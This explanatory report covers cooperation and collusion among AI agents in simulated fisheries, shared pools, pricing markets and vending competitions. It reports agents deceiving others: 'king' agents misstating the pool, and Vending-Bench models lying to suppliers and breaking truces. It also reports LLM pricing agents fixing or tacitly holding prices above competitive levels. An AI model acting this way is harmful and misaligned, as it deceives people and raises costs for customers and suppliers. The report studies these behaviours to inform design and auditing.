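Agents can also agree on a limit before anyone exceeds it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fishery in which agents must learn from experience how their effort affects the catch and the stock. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish and may punish another at a loss to itself. It also sees how some others have done, so it can imitate the successful ones. Finally, each agent proposes a rule for the group and they vote. A run ends when the fish run out, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

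The researchers first tried this with simple programs that proposed numerical caps on each member's catch. The group adopted the median proposal, which is hard to manipulate. If five agents propose 8, 9, 10, 12 and 20, the median is 10. If the last agent proposes 100 instead, the median stays at 10, while the average rises from 11.8 to 27.8. Language models instead voted on short written rules, and each judged for itself whether the others had complied.

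Gupta and colleagues then removed voting, imitation or both for three of the models. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only imitate and 16.2 for groups that could do neither. Voting alone worked especially well for agents that started with selfish attitudes, which lasted 38.2 rounds. In some cases, groups lasted longer with voting alone than with both, probably because agents that imitate may copy whoever has just caught the most. Voting alone helped GPT-4o little, and its groups lasted only 16.7 rounds.

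The researchers didn't test the language models without punishment, so we don't know how much it contributed to these results. Among the simple programs, switching punishment off after 15 rounds made the stock collapse sooner. A strict rule can also fail. Where fish were plentiful, some groups of smaller models that started with altruistic attitudes caught too little and starved.

Groups may also be reluctant to vote for penalties. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules that LLM agents wrote for themselves with rules that an outside optimization program developed. The agents tended to avoid sanctions on their own members, while the program adopted them. When agents wrote a rule for adjusting contributions, nobody in the simulation carried it out, and each agent decided for itself whether to comply.

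### When one agent has more power

A limit that binds only the weaker agents may achieve little. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tests this with four agents that share a pool of $120. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, so they can safely take $60 in total, or $15 each. In the equal version, all four choose at once and can each take up to $30. A "boss" has the same cap but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything left.

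On average across eleven models, a boss reduced the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds by 34.5%, and a king reduced it by 72.7%. The main difference between them is that the king has no cap, so even a loose cap on the most powerful agent seems to prevent much of the damage. Four agents taking $30 each can still empty the pool in one round, whereas a cap of $15 would have guaranteed that it survived.

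Taking everything was a bad choice even for a selfish king. Each agent earns points equal to a third of the dollars it takes plus a quarter of the dollars the group leaves. If the three others take $15 each, a king that also takes $15 earns 5 + 15 = 20 points and can repeat this every round. A king that takes the remaining $75 earns 25 points once and nothing afterwards.

Poor arithmetic can't fully explain the collapses. GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount on every question of a separate test, but its groups collapsed in the first round when they had a king. The title "king" didn't seem to matter either, since neutral labels made no clear difference for the two models tested with them. GPT-4o kings took $17.40 in the first round, close to the $18.16 that people took in a similar experiment. GPT-4o mini kings took $72.60.

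In another version, the king announced the size of the pool before the others chose, and the share of runs that lasted fell by 87.3%. Across six models, the announcement was false in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of these kings understated the pool, which leads the others to take less and leaves more for the king. It is therefore a serious risk for agents to rely on a rival's report of what is left, or to base a quota on it.

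### An allocation rule tested on people

Central control can also help a group if it serves the group's interests. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI system to divide a shared pool among four people. In each round, the system gives the players some or all of the pool, and they decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40%, so if the system hands out the whole pool, they must return about 71% to refill it. Players don't know which round will be the last, and they can't talk to or punish one another.

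Two obvious rules worked badly. When shares were equal, players could keep everything they received without losing their place, and only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four still taking part. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, a player who returned nothing got nothing and so could never return anything again. Under this rule, 60% of games reached the end, but never with all four players.

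The AI system learned its rule on simulated players that imitated real ones. With new human players, it produced about 150% more for the group than the proportional rule did, and distributed it more equally. It shared more evenly when the pool was full. When the pool was low, it cut off free-riders, typically for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Because the system imposed the penalty, no player had to use their own resources to punish others. This avoids the free-riding that occurs when players must punish each other and some leave it to the rest.

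Koster and colleagues turned this behaviour into a formula that people could understand. Each player gets *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's share of the last returns), where *R* is the size of the pool and *w* = (*R*/200)²². When the pool is full, at 200, *w* is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 180, *w* is only about 0.1, so shares depend almost entirely on what players returned.

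The formula did about as well as the original AI system. A retrained system later produced slightly higher earnings but less equality, and players preferred the formula, which they considered fairer and easier to understand. They had also received a much clearer explanation of the formula, which may partly explain their preference. The participants were all from Britain and the United States. The system also decided how much each could take, so the result may not apply to a resource that people can take from freely. Nobody has shown that LLM agents would respond to the formula as people did.

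### Controls for a shared platform

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, recommends that when agents from several organisations share a platform, the organisations agree on usage limits for their agents or give them explicit sustainability goals. It also recommends running the agents together in a simulation before deploying them. The platform should then control access through prices, quotas or rationing.

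The report recommends circuit breakers as a last resort. When total use passes a threshold, they automatically slow requests and can eventually pause the whole system. Unlike Anthropic's five-hour and weekly limits, which apply to each subscriber separately, a circuit breaker can catch a case in which every agent stays within its own quota but the total is still too high.

The report presents a framework and includes no tests of these controls. The evidence above supports platform-enforced quotas more than goals in a prompt, since an agent can ignore or misread a goal. Enforced quotas can still go wrong if they rely on what agents say, because, according to the report, an agent may misstate its priority or need.

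It also advises platforms to keep the circuit breaker's thresholds secret, so agents can't learn to stay just below them. But honest users can't plan around a limit they don't know, and Koster's players preferred a rule they understood. A platform could publish each agent's quota and hide only the emergency threshold.

All of this requires an operator with authority over every participant. That operator needs limits too, because it holds much the same power as the king. No one has such authority on the open internet, where a service can only ration access to itself, as curl does by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests.

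## When does cooperation among competing agents harm others?

Cooperation among competing agents harms others when its gains come from people outside the group. Sellers that stop undercutting one another earn more by charging customers more, and the customers usually lose more than the sellers gain. In several experiments, LLM agents told only to make a profit have kept prices high, even when they couldn't message each other. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the collective outcome includes customers as well as sellers.

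### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit. Prices are whole numbers. Everyone buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sales if their prices match. Two hundred people would buy one unit each at a price of 10, and each price increase of 1 would reduce the number of buyers by ten.

If the sellers compete, each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches 11. If they agree on the price that is best for the pair, they charge 20. In the table, the buyers' gain is the most each buyer would have paid minus the actual price, added up over all buyers.

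| | Competing, price 11 | Agreed, price 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 190 | 100 |
| Profit of each seller | 95 | 500 |
| Buyers' gain | 1,805 | 500 |
| Sellers and buyers together | 1,995 | 1,500 |

The agreement earns the sellers 810 more in total and costs the buyers 1,305. The 100 people who still buy pay 900 of that in higher prices. The 90 people who no longer buy lose the other 405, which nobody receives.

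The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two kettle shops described earlier. A seller that breaks the agreement by charging 19 sells 110 units and earns 990 instead of 500. But if cheating leads to permanent competition, keeping the agreement is more profitable when the chance of another round is at least about 55%. With eight sellers, each earns only 125 from the agreement, so the chance must be at least about 90%. Repeated interaction can therefore sustain a cartel, just as it can sustain cooperation on a shared task.

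Games used to test cooperation can also leave out the party that cooperation harms. The traveler's dilemma, one of the games in CoopEval, comes from a story about two passengers who claim compensation for identical souvenirs that an airline has damaged. If the passengers cooperate by both making high claims, the airline pays more, but the game doesn't count the airline's loss.

### Agents that set prices

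*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) provided early evidence of collusion between LLM agents. Two GPT-4 agents each set one firm's price for 300 periods. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profits, but they couldn't communicate. The researchers told them to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or that their rival was a program. Prices quickly settled above the competitive level.

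The wording of the prompt affected how much buyers paid. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices, and the two firms together earned almost as much as a single owner of both could have. Agents given the first version already had the information about lower prices, since they stated it when asked.

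The agents seem to have kept prices up partly because they feared a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an early period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the unit cost and the price that would maximize the two firms' combined profit. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered the agent's price by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. The high prices persisted when the researchers used GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing algorithms.

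Anthropic ran a similar game in August 2026 with three to eight agents, each trying to maximize its own profit and paying the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agent would cover which niche. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

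Matching prices aren't proof of collusion, since the two sellers in the example above charge the same price whether they compete at 11 or collude at 20. Anthropic calls the behavior collusion but doesn't give the prices, so readers can't tell how far the prices were above the competitive level. The agreed minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues calculated the competitive price for their market, so their experiment is better evidence that agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

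### Saving on bids and holding back output

Yao, Chen and Zhang studied cooperation in two games with agents running on Gemini Pro. In the capacity game described earlier, agents bid for shares of a network and pay what they bid. In Cournot competition, each agent chooses how much to produce, and its profit per unit falls as total output rises. Agents told to maximize their profit for only the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. Agents told that they would play several rounds and that everyone could gain at once moved toward the result best for the group.

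In the capacity game, much of the cooperation came from the prompt, which explained that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep their shares and pay less. It also suggested signaling with a low bid and punishing anyone who took advantage. The result therefore shows that agents can follow a hint to cooperate, but it is little evidence of whether they would think of cooperating themselves.

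The next table compares competition with full cooperation for two agents. It treats the agents in the Cournot game as sellers with no production costs, in a market where the price is 15 minus total output.

| | Competing | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **Network capacity** | | |
| Each agent's bid | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Each agent's share | Half | Half |
| Each agent's gain after paying | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Operator's income | 1.0 | 0.2 |
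| **Cournot competition** | | |
| Each seller's output | 5 | 3.75 |
| Market price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Each seller's profit | 25 | 28.1 |
| Buyers' gain | 50 | 28.1 |

When the agents cooperate by bidding less, they still use the whole network and divide it as before. Together they pay the operator 0.8 less. If the operator is a company whose own teams bid with internal credits, the lower bids harm no one. In the Cournot game, the sellers cooperate by producing less, which raises the price. Together they gain about 6, and the buyers lose about 22. Yao, Chen and Zhang call the cooperative result in both games the social optimum because they add up only the agents' payoffs.

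Lower bids cause harm if the operator depends on the money. According to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*, the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a raw material for plastics, a total of €260 million in 2020 for coordinating to push down the price they paid. US courts generally treat such agreements between buyers like price-fixing between sellers, unless they are part of a legitimate joint project.

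The Cournot agents also defended their arrangement. By round 5, both had cut output from 5 to 3.75. When the researchers made one of them produce 5.625 in round 6, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 once its rival had cut back. The same mix of retaliation and forgiveness that would protect the fish in a shared fishery protects the high price here. Cooperation broke down in the last two rounds, when there was little or no time left for retaliation.

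### Rival vending machines

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the testing company Andon Labs, describes a test in which a single agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent's score is its final bank balance. In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

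Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that over all the runs with these models, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. At one point, Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against the practice, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

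A seller that breaks a cartel agreement hurts the other members but can help customers. Training agents to keep their promises could therefore make cartels more stable, unless the agents also refuse to join them.

Some newer models refuse to collude. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, but its successor Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The other two models in that test didn't collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average balance of $10,530, so an agent can do well in the Arena without fixing prices. Four games among the same three models are too few to show that they would also refuse to collude with other rivals.

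Newer models have not always colluded less than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less than earlier models did. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later game in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to start price collusion. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

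Agents that refused to collude could still be dishonest with others. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had. The score counts only the agent's own money, so money gained through deception raises it as much as money earned through better service.

### Do separate channels or different models help?

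Removing private channels is not enough to prevent collusion. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, prices stayed high without messages, and Anthropic's agents needed only a public listings board to match prices. Removing the channel may still lower prices, but Anthropic doesn't report price levels with and without it. An alternative is to keep the channel and record it, since the agents' messages would show any explicit agreement.

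Limiting what agents know about their rivals may do more to prevent such cooperation. In Yao, Chen and Zhang's games with more than two agents, cooperation failed when agents saw only the total of everyone's actions, although that was all they needed to calculate their profits. Agents also became erratic, which could cause other problems. Sellers in a real market can usually look up one another's prices, because customers need to see them.

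Varying the models has mixed results. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four agents price similar products for 200 periods without communicating. Lee tested 11 combinations of four small models, with 20 runs each. The unit cost was 1, the competitive price was 1.33, and the best price for the sellers as a group was 2.05. In the table, a seller score of 0 means sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means they earned the most they could as a group. A buyer score of 1 means buyers did as well as under competition, and 0 means they did as badly as under a monopoly.

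| Sellers | Average price | Seller score | Buyer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
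| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Pairing Gemini with Claude produced the most collusion of all. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped reacting, so prices stayed at the level they had reached.

Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and after Lee corrected for multiple comparisons, that difference was significant on only one of two tests. The mix of models also may not have caused the difference. The GPT agents kept changing their prices, which unsettled every market they were in, and Lee didn't test a market with only the other three models.

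### What can audits and the law catch?

Auditors who look only at profits can miss the harm. The four GPT agents' prices drifted so high that many customers stopped buying, and those who remained paid more than a monopoly would have charged. Because of the lost sales, the agents earned less than competing sellers would have, which an auditor might mistake for a sign of fierce competition. Auditors therefore need to compare prices with costs and with an estimate of the competitive price. Lee could calculate that price exactly, but auditors of a real market would have to estimate both costs and demand.

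A company can check whether its pricing agent is likely to collude by running it in a simulated market before using it, with several versions of the prompt, and seeing where prices settle. This would tell the company more than asking the model about its intentions. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

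A rule in the prompt is also weak protection against collusion. Lee describes an experiment from *Institutional AI* (2026) with pairs of sellers. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but enforcement from outside the agents did.

Competition law can provide outside enforcement, but it generally requires an agreement between the firms. The price floors in Anthropic's private channel look like such an agreement. Agents that only read each other's public prices are a harder case, because their owners may never have intended to collude. A US Justice Department official, quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But Berger, Kavanagh and colleagues say in *Algorithmic Pricing* that it is still unresolved when pricing by algorithm becomes unlawful coordination.

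Firms can also face legal trouble for sharing data through a third party. Berger and colleagues discuss litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends prices using competitors' nonpublic information. Levine, Hampton and Matheson (2026), in *Frozen Potato Ruling Highlights Data-Sharing Antitrust Risk*, describe a September 2026 US decision in which even old, anonymized and combined market data created legal risk.

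Even when collusion is clear, it can be hard to decide who should be held responsible. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini kept the price up while DeepSeek charged about six cents less. A regulator looking for the seller that led prices upward would identify Gemini, even though DeepSeek earned more without ever raising its price.

The evidence on real markets mostly concerns older pricing software. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues report that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but no experiment described here measures their effect on fares.

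### Whose goal is collective?

A designer must decide whose outcomes count, and by how much, before encouraging agents to cooperate. In the two-seller example, a score that includes only the sellers favors the price of 20, while one that counts everyone equally favors 11. The price of 20 scores better only if a loss to a buyer counts for less than about 62% of an equal gain to a seller.

The designer should also work out how the agents will gain from cooperating. When four researchers in one lab agree which jobs to drop from a shared token budget, they gain by wasting fewer tokens, and no outsider loses. But if agents gain by raising a price, paying a supplier less or reducing output, somebody outside the group probably loses. That person may have no agent to object for them. Even if they do, it may not protect them, since *Institutional AI* cites research in which platforms and sellers separately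 learned to exploit the biases of buyers' shopping agents.

The same agents may need to cooperate on one matter and compete on another. If two delivery companies share a loading bay, their agents should agree on when each company uses it, so that vans don't sit idling in a queue, but they should set their delivery charges independently. The designer could provide a booking system that accepts only a time and a vehicle number, and bar the agents that set prices from using it.
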